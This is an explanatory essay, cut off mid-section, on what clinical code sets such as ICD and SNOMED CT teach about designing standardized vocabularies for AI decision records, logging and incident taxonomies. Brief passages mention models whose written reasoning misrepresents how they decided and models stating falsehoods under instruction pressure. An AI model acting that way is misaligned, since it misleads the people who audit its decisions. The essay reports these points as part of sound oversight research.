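# What clinical coding systems teach about standardized vocabularies for AI decision records

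## What clinical code sets and AI decision records are

Clinical coding means translating a doctor's account of a patient into identifiers from a fixed list, called a code set. Each identifier stands for a category, and whoever fills in the record must choose from the categories listed. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the best-known code set, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Governments use it to count deaths and illnesses, and hospitals in many countries use a local version to claim payment. Another large code set, SNOMED CT, is used mainly to describe patients in electronic health records.

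Laws, technical standards and researchers now call for AI systems to store a similar record of what they decided in a particular case and on what grounds, often chosen from a fixed list. Most of these lists are new. Medicine has used such lists for more than a century, and many of their problems have been measured. Whether that experience applies to AI depends on what the two kinds of record are. The clinical kind is easiest to understand by following one patient through the coding process.

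### One patient, two codes

In an invented case, an 81-year-old woman with long-standing coronary disease comes to an American hospital short of breath and dies there six days later. Her doctors write many pages of notes, which cover a suspected pneumonia that a scan rules out, a spell of kidney trouble, and a diagnosis of acute diastolic heart failure, in which a stiff heart suddenly fails to fill properly between beats. The notes are free text, meaning ordinary sentences. They are already selective, because the doctors write down only what seems relevant and what they have time for.

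Once the stay is over, a coder goes through the record. A coder is any person or program, including an AI model, that assigns the codes. Here it is a certified professional who has probably never met the patient. The coder picks a principal diagnosis code, secondary codes for her other conditions, and codes for any procedures. A program then sorts the stay into a Diagnosis Related Group (DRG), a class of stays that should cost a hospital roughly the same. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software to determine the incidence* describes this process and reports that in 1983 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, made ICD and DRG codes the basis of its inpatient payments. A DRG can have up to three tiers, depending on the patient's other coded conditions. Many pages of notes are reduced to perhaps a dozen codes, and then to one group with one price,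 so the hospital has a financial stake in what the coder finds.

Coders usually work after the patient is discharged. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for people who build prediction models from hospital data, warns that diagnosis codes do not show when a doctor reached the diagnosis. The codes alone do not show whether the kidney trouble began on the second day or the fifth. The guide adds that a code sometimes stands for a condition the doctors only considered, so the pneumonia that the scan ruled out may still appear in the data.

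Codes can be inaccurate even when clinicians who met the patient choose them. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* examined four public emergency departments in Tasmania where clinicians select the codes, and found 66.8% of the codes accurate and 73.6% usable for audit or research. Only 4.3% were plainly incorrect, so most of the codes that fell short seem to have been imprecise, as might be expected when clinicians have more urgent work.

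Her death enters the statistics through a separate process. Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith (2011), in *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death*, list what a country needs to turn deaths into statistics: some form of death report, a classification of diseases, and rules for selecting a single cause for each person. In the United States the funeral director collects the personal details from the family, obtains a signed medical certificate from the physician, and files the completed form with the local registrar. The physician lists the causes backward in time, from the immediate cause to the underlying one, which started the sequence. For this patient the physician writes "acute heart failure" on the top line and "chronic ischaemic heart disease", the coronary disease she had had for years, on the line below. A coder or a program then applies the selection rules.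 In the simplest case the condition on the lowest line counts as the underlying cause, provided it could have caused everything above it. The National Center for Health Statistics compiles the national figures from the states' records.

The hospital's payment therefore rests on heart failure, while the national table of underlying causes shows one more death from ischaemic heart disease and no heart failure at all. Both codes are right. They serve different purposes, and someone who has only one of them cannot work out the other. (Statisticians also keep files with every condition on the certificate, but the headline figures use one cause per death.)

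Errors on death certificates are common and hard to correct afterwards. Moriyama and colleagues report that in the 1950s, about a quarter of US certificates had mistakes in how the causes were ordered or arranged that would have justified querying the doctor. The national office had been sending queries on less than 1% of certificates, and it stopped around then because of the cost.

Some omissions are deliberate. In *The History of Information Infrastructures*, Bowker (1996) describes how the Dutch state changed its death certificates in 1927 so that doctors could give the family a diagnosis that spared its feelings and send the real cause to the statistical office on an anonymous form. Amsterdam soon recorded considerably more deaths from syphilis, cancer, diabetes and suicide, and fewer from benign tumours and from secondary conditions such as peritonitis. The figures probably shifted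 so fast because doctors were more candid on a form the family would not read.

WHO now offers software for much of this route. *From Medical Certification of Cause of Death to Statistics* (2026), a WHO webinar held in September, presented the tools together and included a speaker from Rwanda's National Identification Agency on mortality reporting under ICD-11, the newest revision. The tools include DORIS, which processes death certificates, and ANACoD, which checks whether the resulting figures are plausible. Such software applies the selection rules the same way every time, but it cannot restore information the doctor left off the certificate.

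### Counting and describing

ICD is a classification, a code set built for counting, in which every case goes into exactly one category. SNOMED CT is a terminology, a code set built for describing, in which a case may carry many linked concepts. The distinction between counting and describing predates both systems. In 1839 William Farr, who compiled the first official mortality statistics for England and Wales, complained that people used three or four names for one disease and the same name for three or four different diseases. He wanted both an agreed vocabulary and a short list of groups for counting. He found most existing schemes too detailed for counting, because fine categories hold too few deaths to support any inference.

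The woman's diagnosis shows how much the two designs differ. In the international version of ICD-10, heart failure has the code I50, in the chapter on diseases of the circulatory system. Below it are three finer codes, for congestive heart failure, left ventricular failure and heart failure "unspecified". There is no separate code for acute or diastolic heart failure. The American version, which hospitals use for billing, is more detailed and has a code for acute diastolic heart failure, I50.31. In both versions the diagnosis has only one place, so a clerk who adds up the chapters will count each case once. The drawback is that the classification needs residual categories, such as "unspecified", for whatever the named categories leave out.

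SNOMED CT represents the same diagnosis as a concept in a network. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* gives the example of heart failure. "Cardiac insufficiency" and "weak heart" are synonyms for one concept, "Heart failure (disorder)" (identifier 84114007). "Acute diastolic heart failure" is a separate concept with two ancestors, "Acute heart failure" and "Diastolic heart failure", so a search for either ancestor will find a patient recorded with it. More than a hundred kinds of attribute can link one concept to another, such as a procedure to a part of the body. If no existing concept fits, a user can build one by combining others, which is called post-coordination.

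All this makes the terminology good for finding patients but awkward for counting them. Adding the acute cases to the diastolic ones counts this woman twice. Moriyama and colleagues give the same two features, fine detail and multiple hierarchies, as the reasons such systems serve statistics less well. Conversely, WHO warned users in ICD-10 that the classification is "neither intended nor suitable for indexing of distinct clinical entities," although hospitals had been using it for much the same purpose for decades.

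In practice, the two are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Bowker points out that ICD has no single organizing principle. Some categories follow the cause of a disease, others follow its site in the body or the test that detects it, and political considerations have shaped still others. ICD also allows an exception to the one-category rule. *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision* (1995), a briefing from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), gives the example of tuberculosis of the spine, which is coded A18.0 as an infection and M49.0 as a disease of the skeleton. A dagger marks the first code and an asterisk the second, so that a hospital can record both while a table of causes counts only the infection.

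### How each system came about

ICD goes back to 1893, when Jacques Bertillon, chief of statistics for the city of Paris, presented a classification to the International Statistical Institute in Chicago. It had three lists, of 44, 99 and 161 conditions. The shorter lists summarized the longer ones, so an office could choose its level of detail and still compare its figures with others. Bertillon also had sickness in mind, so the longest list included conditions that seldom or never killed anyone, printed in italics. People often call it a list of 161 causes of death, which is slightly inaccurate. French towns had been trying the scheme since 1885. Bertillon had written their clerks a kind of dictionary that showed which category each disease name belonged to, and some rules. One rule was that a clerk should classify what the doctor wrote and not guess at what the doctor meant.

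An international conference made the first revision in 1900, and others followed about every ten years. After the Second World War, the newly founded WHO took over the work from the French government and the bodies that had shared it. Its first assembly adopted the sixth revision on 24 July 1948. ICD-6 had roughly 800 categories and covered illness as well as death. Hong and Zeng (2022), in *International Classification of Diseases (ICD)*, treat ICD-6 as the turning point, when "list" became "classification" in the title. They say ICD-10 was adopted in May 1990 and took effect in January 1993. By then, according to PAHO, Bertillon's 161 conditions had grown to 2,036 categories, not counting finer subdivisions.

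SNOMED began with pathologists, who needed to find old case records, tissue slides and photographs. In 1965 the College of American Pathologists published the Systematized Nomenclature of Pathology (SNOP), which described each observation by four independent attributes: where in the body it was, what the tissue looked like, what had caused it, and how function had changed. The College later extended the idea to the rest of medicine, and SNOMED International's *What is an antecedent version of SNOMED CT?* dates the main versions of SNOMED to 1974, 1979 and 1993.

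SNOMED CT's other source is the Read codes, which James Read, a British general practitioner, developed for family doctors in the 1980s, starting from ICD-9. *Modelling Conditions and Health Care Processes in Electronic Health Records* counts more than 98,000 of them, including 13HV400, "Seven year itch—marital". In 2002 the College merged its terminology with the National Health Service's successor to the Read codes to create SNOMED CT. Five years later a new body with nine member countries, now called SNOMED International, bought the rights for $7.8 million, as Digital Health's *SNOMED sold to new standards organisation* (2007) reported.

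ICD-11, in effect since 1 January 2022, is an attempt to combine a classification and a clinical terminology in one system. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) describes more than 17,000 diagnostic categories on top of an embedded terminology, with post-coordination for details such as severity or the side of the body.

According to the fact sheet, dated May 2026, 132 countries are "at various stages of implementation" of ICD-11, which can mean anything from translating it to using it routinely. WHO gave the same number in May 2024. A more concrete figure is the 70,000 death certificates processed through WHO's online ICD-11 interface in three months. Around 15 million people die worldwide in that time, so this is less than half a percent of deaths. Countries can also run the software offline, so the true share of deaths coded in ICD-11 must be higher.

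Countries face no penalty for adopting ICD-11 late and may keep ICD-10 for as long as necessary, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, a page of questions and answers last updated in December 2025. WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018. In Germany, the responsible federal institute said on 2 December 2026, about ten months after a German test version came out, that it could not foresee when ICD-11 would replace ICD-10 for official purposes. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *ICD-11* (2026), the institute first wants to evaluate the effects on payment for clinics and hospitals, on quality assurance and on the formula that moves money between health insurers. The institute says it also has to take into account SNOMED CT, a separate terminology that Germany is introducing, although WHO maintains that ICD-11 needs no other terminology to work.

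### Records of what an AI system decided

An AI decision record is a stored entry of what an AI system decided in one case and the stated reasons for it. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen loan applications, and the model turns one down. The record might hold the date, the model's version, the outcome and a code for "income too low". The raw trace is the uncoded material behind the record, roughly as a hospital chart is the material behind an ICD code. Here it would include the application form, the bank's instructions to the model, the model's tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a credit bureau's), its output, and any reasoning it wrote out before answering.

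A trace is only roughly comparable to a patient's chart, because the two are made differently. A chart holds what people chose to write, while software records a trace automatically and can keep every word that went into the model and every word that came out. The trace still doesn't fully show how the model reached its decision, since the text leaves out the model's internal computation, and the model's written reasoning may be an incomplete or misleading account of it. However, the bank can change one line of the application and run the model again to see whether the answer changes, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

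The value of a decision record depends heavily on who or what writes it. The model that made the decision can write it, much as the Tasmanian clinicians coded their own patients, but then the stated grounds are another output of the system under scrutiny. A second model can read the trace and assign codes afterwards, like a hospital coder. This is cheap enough for millions of cases, but the second model has no information about the grounds beyond what the trace contains. A person can also write the record, but this is too expensive for most high-volume uses. Finally, the software around the model can log what happened, which works very well for the time, the version and the tools called, but cannot supply a reason. Real records will often combine these sources, such as a time stamp from the software and a reason from the model, and a reader who does not know where each entry came from may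 trust them equally.

People already use or have proposed fixed codes for quite different parts of such a record:

- The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can log events automatically, and engineers have published standard names for events such as a call to a model or to a tool.
- EU law also requires online platforms to produce a statement of reasons for each content moderation decision, a coded record that includes the ground for the decision and whether automation played a part.
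- US lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons, and federal regulations include a form with sample reasons to tick, such as too little income for the amount requested.
- Public databases and international bodies sort reports of harm involving AI into incident categories, for example by the kind of harm and its severity.
- Researchers label the sentences of a model's written reasoning by type, such as making a plan, recalling a fact or checking a result.
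- Researchers have also drawn up lists of values, such as honesty or the avoidance of harm, and tagged models' answers with the ones they express.

Each of these involves the old choice between counting and describing. If the bank's record has room for only one reason, the totals will add up to the number of refusals, but an applicant with two problems will appear to have had one. Allowing four reasons gives a fuller description of each refusal, but the totals no longer add up to the number of refusals.

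Some problems of clinical coding should be smaller when the thing coded is an AI decision. A program does not get tired, and a bank that has kept its raw traces could recode ten years of old decisions at little cost. Other problems could easily get worse. In making the case for ICD-11, WHO notes that AI systems trained on health data "do not learn from raw clinical observation" but from observation that someone has already encoded. If developers train later models on AI decision records, a badly drawn category will affect future decisions as well as past statistics. AI decisions also raise a difficulty with no close parallel in the woman's case. Her heart was failing whether or not anybody coded it, and a pathologist could in principle have checked. It is much less clear that a model that refuses a loan has a reason of the kind on the bank's list.

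## Choosing the fields and drawing the categories

The designer of a record must decide which fields to include, such as the time, the outcome or the reason, and which categories people may enter in each. Both decisions depend on what the record is for.

In an invented example, a European home insurer lets an AI agent handle small claims. The agent reads the claim, the policy and any photographs, then pays the claim, denies it or escalates it to a human claims handler. One customer asks for €4,200 to replace a kitchen floor after a leak. The policy covers sudden leaks and excludes gradual ones. The photographs show dark staining under the boards, and the plumber noted a corroded joint on the invoice. The agent concludes that the pipe had been leaking for months and denies the claim.

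Several people may want to use the record of that denial. The customer wants a ground specific enough to dispute. A claims manager wants to know how many denials rest on the gradual-leak exclusion, and a supervisor wants to compare that number with other insurers'. An engineer wants to find the denials in which the agent read too much into a photograph. Medical vocabularies have a similar range of users. Schulz and Klein (2008), in *SNOMED CT*, list retrieving patient data, supporting decisions, comparing cases, research, billing and health statistics among the tasks that people expect them to support. A vocabulary becomes hard to build when it has to serve all its users at once. Small special-purpose vocabularies are not especially hard to build, and *Why is terminology hard* points out that dozens exist and that people built most of them fairly quickly.

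### Codes now, or free text coded later

Fixed codes exist mainly so that people can count records. If every denial carries one reason from a list of forty, the manager can quickly see that denials for gradual leaks doubled in March. The supervisor can add up the figures from ten insurers, provided all ten use the same list in the same way. Codes also make searching more reliable. A free-text search for "gradual leak" will miss records containing "long-term seepage" and return records in which the agent ruled out a gradual leak.

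A fixed form also makes gaps visible. If the record has a field for whether a person reviewed the decision, a blank shows that this information is missing. When a free-text account doesn't mention a reviewer, the reader can't tell whether nobody reviewed the decision or the writer left the review out.

The argument for free text is that nobody knows beforehand what will matter. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an international standard on AI logging, says in its introduction that "developers and stakeholders cannot fully know what is important to log" before a system is in use, and that what is relevant can change afterwards. Hospitals couldn't fix this problem by recoding old records, because paying people to reread a million charts was too expensive. Using AI models as coders removes most of that cost. Suppose a model costs one dollar per million tokens (a token is a word or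 part of one) and a claim's raw trace runs to 5,000 tokens. Reading a million traces then costs about $5,000. At that price, an insurer could correct a badly drawn category by rerunning the model on the old traces, instead of being left with years of poor data.

This is a strong argument for keeping the categories provisional, but a much weaker one for the fields. A later coder has only what the trace contains, and can't recover which version of the policy applied, or that a handler reviewed the denial and let it stand, if nobody recorded it. The customer also needs a reason with the denial letter, before any later coding takes place. And if ten insurers each code their own text later, they will still need a common list before anyone can compare them.

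How much care the first list of categories needs therefore depends on how long the traces are kept. Traces are full of personal data, which is a reason to delete them early, and after that only the codes remain. An insurer that keeps its traces for ten years can start with a rough list, but one that deletes them after six months is in nearly the same position as a hospital in 1990 and should take as much care over its categories as the hospital had to.

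### What EU law and the draft standard require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but for most systems it doesn't specify which fields to record. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organization that uses the system. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even that list has no field for the reason behind a decision. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months.

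The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to National Law Review. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention home insurance claims, so the duty probably does not apply to the invented insurer.

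The standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to supply the engineering details. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) are writing it jointly. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, had reached the stage at which national bodies comment. Companies that follow the companion are supposed to be presumed to comply with the Act. The catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC draft gives June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition.

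In the version of the standard that went out for a vote in November 2025, a log entry can include a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity label. The standard gives examples of event codes, which are an error, an inference (the model producing an output) and a user's override, but it has no list of permitted codes. The organization decides which events are relevant according to risk, and must explain and justify its criteria in its technical documentation. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, describes the required information mostly in terms of errors: the error code, the failed operation, the retries, the fallback and the escalation. It adds that the standard does not require a fixed schema, although an annex offers a sample data structure.

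The denied claim involves no software error. An insurer could probably satisfy the draft by logging that the agent produced an output at 14:02 and that the output was a denial. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* also argues that many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it, which a list of inputs, outputs and errors does not capture. The freedom the draft allows is understandable in a standard that has to cover both cameras and chatbots, but it means two insurers can both follow the standard and produce logs that nobody can combine.

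### Sorting by cause, site or symptom

Medicine had to choose which feature of a disease to classify by. A lung infection has a cause (a bacterium), a site (the lung) and symptoms (cough and fever), and a list can group cases by any of these. In 1855 an international statistical congress received two rival lists of causes of death. William Farr's kept epidemic diseases together and arranged most others by their place in the body. Marc d'Espine of Geneva grouped diseases by their nature, such as gouty or herpetic. The congress adopted a compromise with 139 headings, but Farr's general arrangement lasted.

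ICD-10 still mixes the principles. Tuberculosis of the lung is in the infections chapter, which is organized by cause. Pneumonia from an unknown organism is in the respiratory chapter, which is organized by site. Unexplained breathlessness is in a chapter for symptoms. Using only one principle would be worse for some users. If the list were organized only by site, cases from a tuberculosis epidemic would be split among the chapters for the lungs, the kidneys and the spine. A list organized only by cause would need an enormous category for "cause unknown", because doctors can usually identify the organ before the cause, and sometimes never identify more than the symptom.

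Grouping cases by cause is the most useful approach for preventing the next one, but it also requires the most knowledge. The same is true for AI. Anyone can see that the agent denied a claim, but establishing that it did so because of a misread photograph takes an investigation, and there may be no budget for one.

### Coarse codes and fine codes

One clear advantage of fine codes is that anyone can combine them into coarse ones, whereas splitting a coarse code requires going back to the source. Bertillon's nested lists relied on this.

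The disadvantages of small categories are less obvious. One, which Farr encountered, is that their counts vary proportionally more by chance. If cases arrive independently, the yearly count in a category that averages 25 cases will typically differ from that average by about five (the square root of 25), or 20%. In a category that averages 2,500, it will typically differ by about 50, or 2%. A manager who splits one large category into a hundred small ones will see alarming rises and falls every year, most of them due to chance.

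A fine code is useful only if the source contains the detail. *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision* reports that when researchers coded 200 German electronic death certificates in ICD-11, 45.7% of the main codes they used were residual ones, possibly because the doctors had not written down what the finer codes required. For AI records, the trace often contains the detail but may lack a determinate answer. If the agent never settled whether a leak had lasted three weeks or three months, a code set with separate categories for the two will force the coder to invent an answer.

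### Ready-made codes and combined codes

Post-coordination lets users record detail without a very long list of codes. Suppose a code set has to cover fractures at 60 sites, on two sides of the body, in four degrees of severity. A ready-made code for every combination would require 60 × 2 × 4 = 480 codes. If users combine the parts themselves, the designer needs only 60 + 2 + 4 = 66. Each further attribute multiplies the number of ready-made codes but only adds to the number of parts.

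Both SNOMED CT and ICD-11 allow this. *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11* (Mabon, Steinum and Chute, 2022) describes how a coder links two or more codes into a cluster that stands for one clinical concept. Stem codes can stand alone, while extension codes, which begin with an X, only add detail to a stem code. For example, the extension code XS6B places a heart patient in the second class of a standard scale of how much the disease limits daily life. According to *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification*, extension codes substantially reduce the number of stem codes that the other chapters need.

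Lee (2013), in *The Science and Practice of SNOMED CT Implementation*, reviewed a decade of publications and interviewed 14 people from 13 health care organizations in eight countries. Two of the recurring problems were that users did not know how to write combined expressions or how to make full use of SNOMED CT's structure when searching.

*Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest trial of ICD-11, a Chinese pilot in which 56 hospitals coded 3.7 million diagnoses in two months. Before the pilot began, coders took two days of online training and then an exam with 25 cases to code. The study analysed the results of one randomly chosen coder from each of 58 hospitals. These coders chose the right main code 92.2% of the time, but their full answer, including any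 required additions, was right only 82.9% of the time. One case was paralysis of one side of the body, left over from an old brain haemorrhage. The full answer links a code for the paralysis to a code for the haemorrhage's lasting effects, so a coder who entered only the first had the right main code but an incomplete record. Ordinary practice may well be less accurate, because these were leading hospitals and the coding software showed the available additions on screen.

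The typical mistake seems to be leaving parts out. *ICD-11 and diabetes* describes a Chilean pilot on 457 hospital discharges, in which reviewers found 33 errors in the main diagnoses, 97% of them missing additions. This mistake is easy to make because the stem code is valid by itself, so the software accepts it and the coder can move on to the next patient. Thorough coding can be a long job, since some cases in a hospital pilot in West China needed up to eight codes.

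Combining codes causes a second problem, even when coders leave nothing out. While preparing to code deaths in ICD-11, the UK's Office for National Statistics found that coders applied extension codes differently because the same idea can be expressed with more than one code. Anyone who searches for one version will miss records that use another. Cancer registry staff had a different problem, because nothing stopped users from combining a stage, a grade and a tumour type that cannot occur together.

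An AI coder should leave out fewer parts, but equivalent expressions are still a problem. If the insurer's list allows both "gradual leak + evidence from photographs" and "photographic evidence + long-term damage", two models may each be consistent and still produce counts that don't match. The insurer can fix this with software that recognizes the two expressions as the same, or with a stricter grammar that allows only one.

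### Cimino's requirements

By the late 1990s, researchers had made most of these mistakes repeatedly. In 1998 James Cimino, a medical informatics researcher at Columbia University, collected the lessons into twelve requirements in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*. The paper synthesizes other people's experience rather than reporting an experiment, but it has remained influential. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* calls the requirements foundational for later clinical terminologies, and SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* explains how SNOMED CT meets each one.

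| Requirement | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Content | The vocabulary covers what its users need to record, and there is a method for adding what is missing. |
| Concept orientation | Each code has exactly one meaning, and each meaning has only one code. |
| Concept permanence | A code keeps its meaning for good. Maintainers may retire it but never reuse it. |
| Nonsemantic identifiers | The identifier itself carries no information, so a concept can move within the hierarchy and keep it. |
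| Polyhierarchy | A concept can have several parents. |
| Formal definitions | The relations that define a concept are in a form that software can process. |
| Rejection of "not elsewhere classified" | No code has a meaning that consists only of what the other codes leave out. |
| Multiple granularities | Users can record a case coarsely or finely, as their purpose requires. |
| Multiple consistent views | Different users can see different parts or levels without contradictions between them. |
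| Context representation | The vocabulary includes rules for which concepts make sense together and where. |
| Graceful evolution | Maintainers document each change and the reason for it. |
| Recognized redundancy | Software can tell when two different expressions mean the same thing. |

Some of these are easy to break by accident. The code I50.31, for acute diastolic heart failure, shows where the condition sits in the classification. If cardiologists decide that the condition belongs elsewhere, the code has to change or become misleading. SNOMED CT's 84114007 has no meaning in itself, so it can stay the same permanently. An insurer that numbers its denial reasons after policy clauses, with code 4.2 for clause 4.2, will have the same problem as I50.31 when it renumbers the policy.

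The ban on "not elsewhere classified" is the most contentious. Cimino objects that such a code has no stable meaning. Suppose the insurer has codes for late claims and gradual leaks, plus one for "denied for a reason not listed". Next year it adds a code for suspected fraud. The catch-all code keeps its name but now covers fewer cases, so anyone reading an old record has to check its date and the list then in force to know which meaning applies.

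The rule against leftover categories seems right for a terminology. If no concept fits, the user can record a broader one or combine several, and the maintainers can add the missing concept. A classification cannot follow the rule because it must have a place for every case, so an insurer that wants to count its denials by reason has to accept a leftover category. The insurer can still keep that category separate from "reason unknown", whereas a list with a single box marked "other" usually mixes the two.

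### How people have built code sets for AI

The people who design code sets for AI face the same choices, mostly without a long record of use to guide them.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) deals mainly with fields. Solozobov, an independent researcher, surveyed more than 25 existing formats for logging automated decisions. Some captured the model's output, while others captured the business rules applied to it, the state of the wider system, or the documentation for auditors, but none captured all four. The proposed Decision Event Schema combines all four in one record per decision, with ten required fields. Its six groups of fields cover the inputs, the logic applied, the other systems involved, the quality of the decision, any human override, and the time.

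Full records of every decision would be expensive, so the schema has three tiers: basic time data for everything, more context for a sample of events that exceed a threshold, and a full record for high-stakes decisions. This is sensible, but somebody has to set the threshold before knowing which cases will matter, and a €4,200 denial could easily end up in the lowest tier. The only testing so far is a calculation in which Solozobov used published benchmarks to estimate whether existing tamper-evident logs could carry the larger records at production speed. Solozobov acknowledges that when a system consists only of a machine-learning model, the schema records what surrounded the output (who authorized it, with what confidence) but not the model's internal reasoning.

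*TRACE*, short for Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence (Chang and Chang, 2026), is a paper from Stanford University and the company Quadrivium AI that deals entirely with reasoning. It proposes a record of what an agent claimed, what kind of reasoning the claim needed, what evidence supported it, what the tests found, what is missing and what verdict followed. Each claim first gets a type and then has to meet the standard of evidence for that type. In the kitchen case, "stains like these usually come with slow leaks" is a claim about association, "a slow leak caused this damage" is a claim about cause, and "the insurer should deny the claim" is a recommendation. Evidence that is good enough to support the association may be far too weak to support the cause.

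TRACE forbids the agent to make any lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, without a record. In Chang and Chang's flood rescue example, a model confidently predicts that a plan will succeed, although its own scores show that the situation is unlike its training data. The record holds the plan back, a drone checks the route, and a different branch goes ahead. They describe this as an illustration, not a result. They have specified a benchmark but left running it to future work, so there is no evidence yet that agents with such records make better decisions, or that two coders would give the same claim the same type.

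Incident databases have had more use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides their taxonomies into those that sort by cause and those that sort by harm. Pittaras and McGregor's Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF, 2023) sorts an incident by the system's purpose, such as recognizing faces, by its technology, and by the technical failure behind the incident. Each label is marked "known" or "potential", presumably because people working from public reports can often only guess at the technical failure. Hoffmann and Frase's framework, published the same year at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts by harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen.

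The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts both, along with two taxonomies from MIT. Its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The database resembles a terminology more than a classification, since each incident can be labeled with a cause, a harm or both. However, nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database, so it can't yet provide complete totals under any of them. Sidhu and colleagues also point to a weakness in sorting by technology. Under a taxonomy from before the transformer, the design behind current language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Harm categories should age more slowly, because people get injured and lose money in much the same ways whatever the software.

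*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) follows medicine most closely. Jeong, a physician, adapted the clinical case report to misbehaving AI models, with 13 sections from identification to follow-up. Jeong sorts the conditions by mechanism, arguing that one symptom can have several causes. For example, a model may state falsehoods because its training data contained errors, or because its instructions pressure it to answer even when it lacks the information. Developers would fix the first problem by retraining the model and the second by improving its instructions.

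In principle that is the right way to sort if the aim is to fix things, but it is unclear whether these mechanisms are the real ones. Jeong drew the five categories from the same 20 cases that they now organize, so their fit is not much of a test. One category, "Stress, Methodology, and Boundary Conditions", reads more like a leftover group than a mechanism. Only one case rests on a controlled experiment, which found that instructions could override a model's cooperative habits strongly in a trust game but hardly at all in chess. No other group has replicated any of the 20. The promised link to treatment is also still missing. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), which sets out the parent framework, describes the theory of treatment as "entirely theoretical". ICD's designers included a chapter for symptoms, such as breathlessness, whose cause is not yet known, and a code set for AI misbehaviour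 probably needs one too.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead drew its categories from cases. The researchers took 700,000 anonymized conversations with the company's model, Claude, from one week in February 2025 and set aside the purely factual ones, which left about 308,000. A Claude model named the values that the assistant's replies expressed in each conversation. The researchers arranged the resulting 3,307 distinct values in a hierarchy with five groups at the top: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

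Building the list up from real cases avoids a common failure, in which a list looks complete when drafted but fits few of the cases it meets in use. It also lets users choose a level of detail, as Bertillon's lists did. But a list built from one week of one product's conversations reflects what people happened to ask that week, and an insurer's agent would presumably produce a different one. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguous values may have been forced into poorly fitting categories, and that having Claude sort Claude's answers may tilt the results towards values such as helpfulness, which the company trained it to show. The study covers far more cases than the other proposals, but it is one company's study of its own model.

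### One denial, coded three ways

The insurer could model its coding of the denial on any of several of these systems. Suppose it first codes the rule that the agent applied, entering "exclusion: gradual leak". The customer can look up the clause and dispute it, and the supervisor can count how often each insurer relies on it. An auditor can at least confirm that the policy contains the clause. But if another customer wrote on the form that the pipe had been dripping for a year, that denial would get the same code, even though it rests on an admission and this one rests on two photographs and a word on an invoice. If the agent started to misread stains, the rule codes would show a rise in gradual leaks, and the manager might think that more pipes were leaking.

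Coding by type of reasoning, roughly as in TRACE, would give "inferred a cause from indirect evidence". The engineer can then pull out every such decision and check a sample. But the code doesn't record the clause, so the customer has nothing to dispute, and the same code would cover a suspicious fire or even a claim the agent paid. The designer also has to decide what the code applies to, because the agent read an invoice, inferred a cause, interpreted a clause and applied it. If the record allows only one type of reasoning, somebody must choose which of these four steps was most important, and that choice will affect the totals as much as anything the agent did.

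The third option is to code the value that the decision served. If the agent remarked in the trace that paying for excluded damage would be unfair to other policyholders, one coder might enter "fairness", while another might just as reasonably enter "accuracy" or "respect for the contract". The code leaves out nearly everything about the case, including the outcome, since an agent can also pay a claim out of fairness. It also omits the value that was outweighed, which here was giving the customer the benefit of the doubt. Across 100,000 decisions, such codes might still reveal something that the other two options miss, for instance that the agent hardly ever mentions the customer's hardship.

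Recording all three works well for searching but helps less with counting. With 40 rules, eight types of reasoning and 25 values, there are 8,000 possible combinations. An insurer that denies 20,000 claims a year would average two or three cases in each, so in practice people would go back to counting one field at a time. If the insurer can maintain only one field well, the rule is probably the best choice, because the customer needs it and an outsider can check at least part of it. A second field might be better used to record whether the agent considered escalating the claim to a person and what it would have needed to see before doing so, since none of the three versions contains this.

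## Assigning codes and measuring whether coders agree

Two people who read the same case may choose different codes from the same code set. For the kitchen-floor claim, one coder might enter "exclusion: gradual leak", while another might notice that the plumber's invoice mentions a corroded joint and enter "exclusion: poor maintenance". If the choice depends on the coder, the insurer's monthly figures will partly reflect who was working.

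The usual test is to give the same cases to two or more coders, who work independently, and then compare their codes. The extent to which the codes match is called inter-coder agreement.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the coders chose the same code. It is easy to understand, but it can overstate how reliably they code when one code is much more common than the others.

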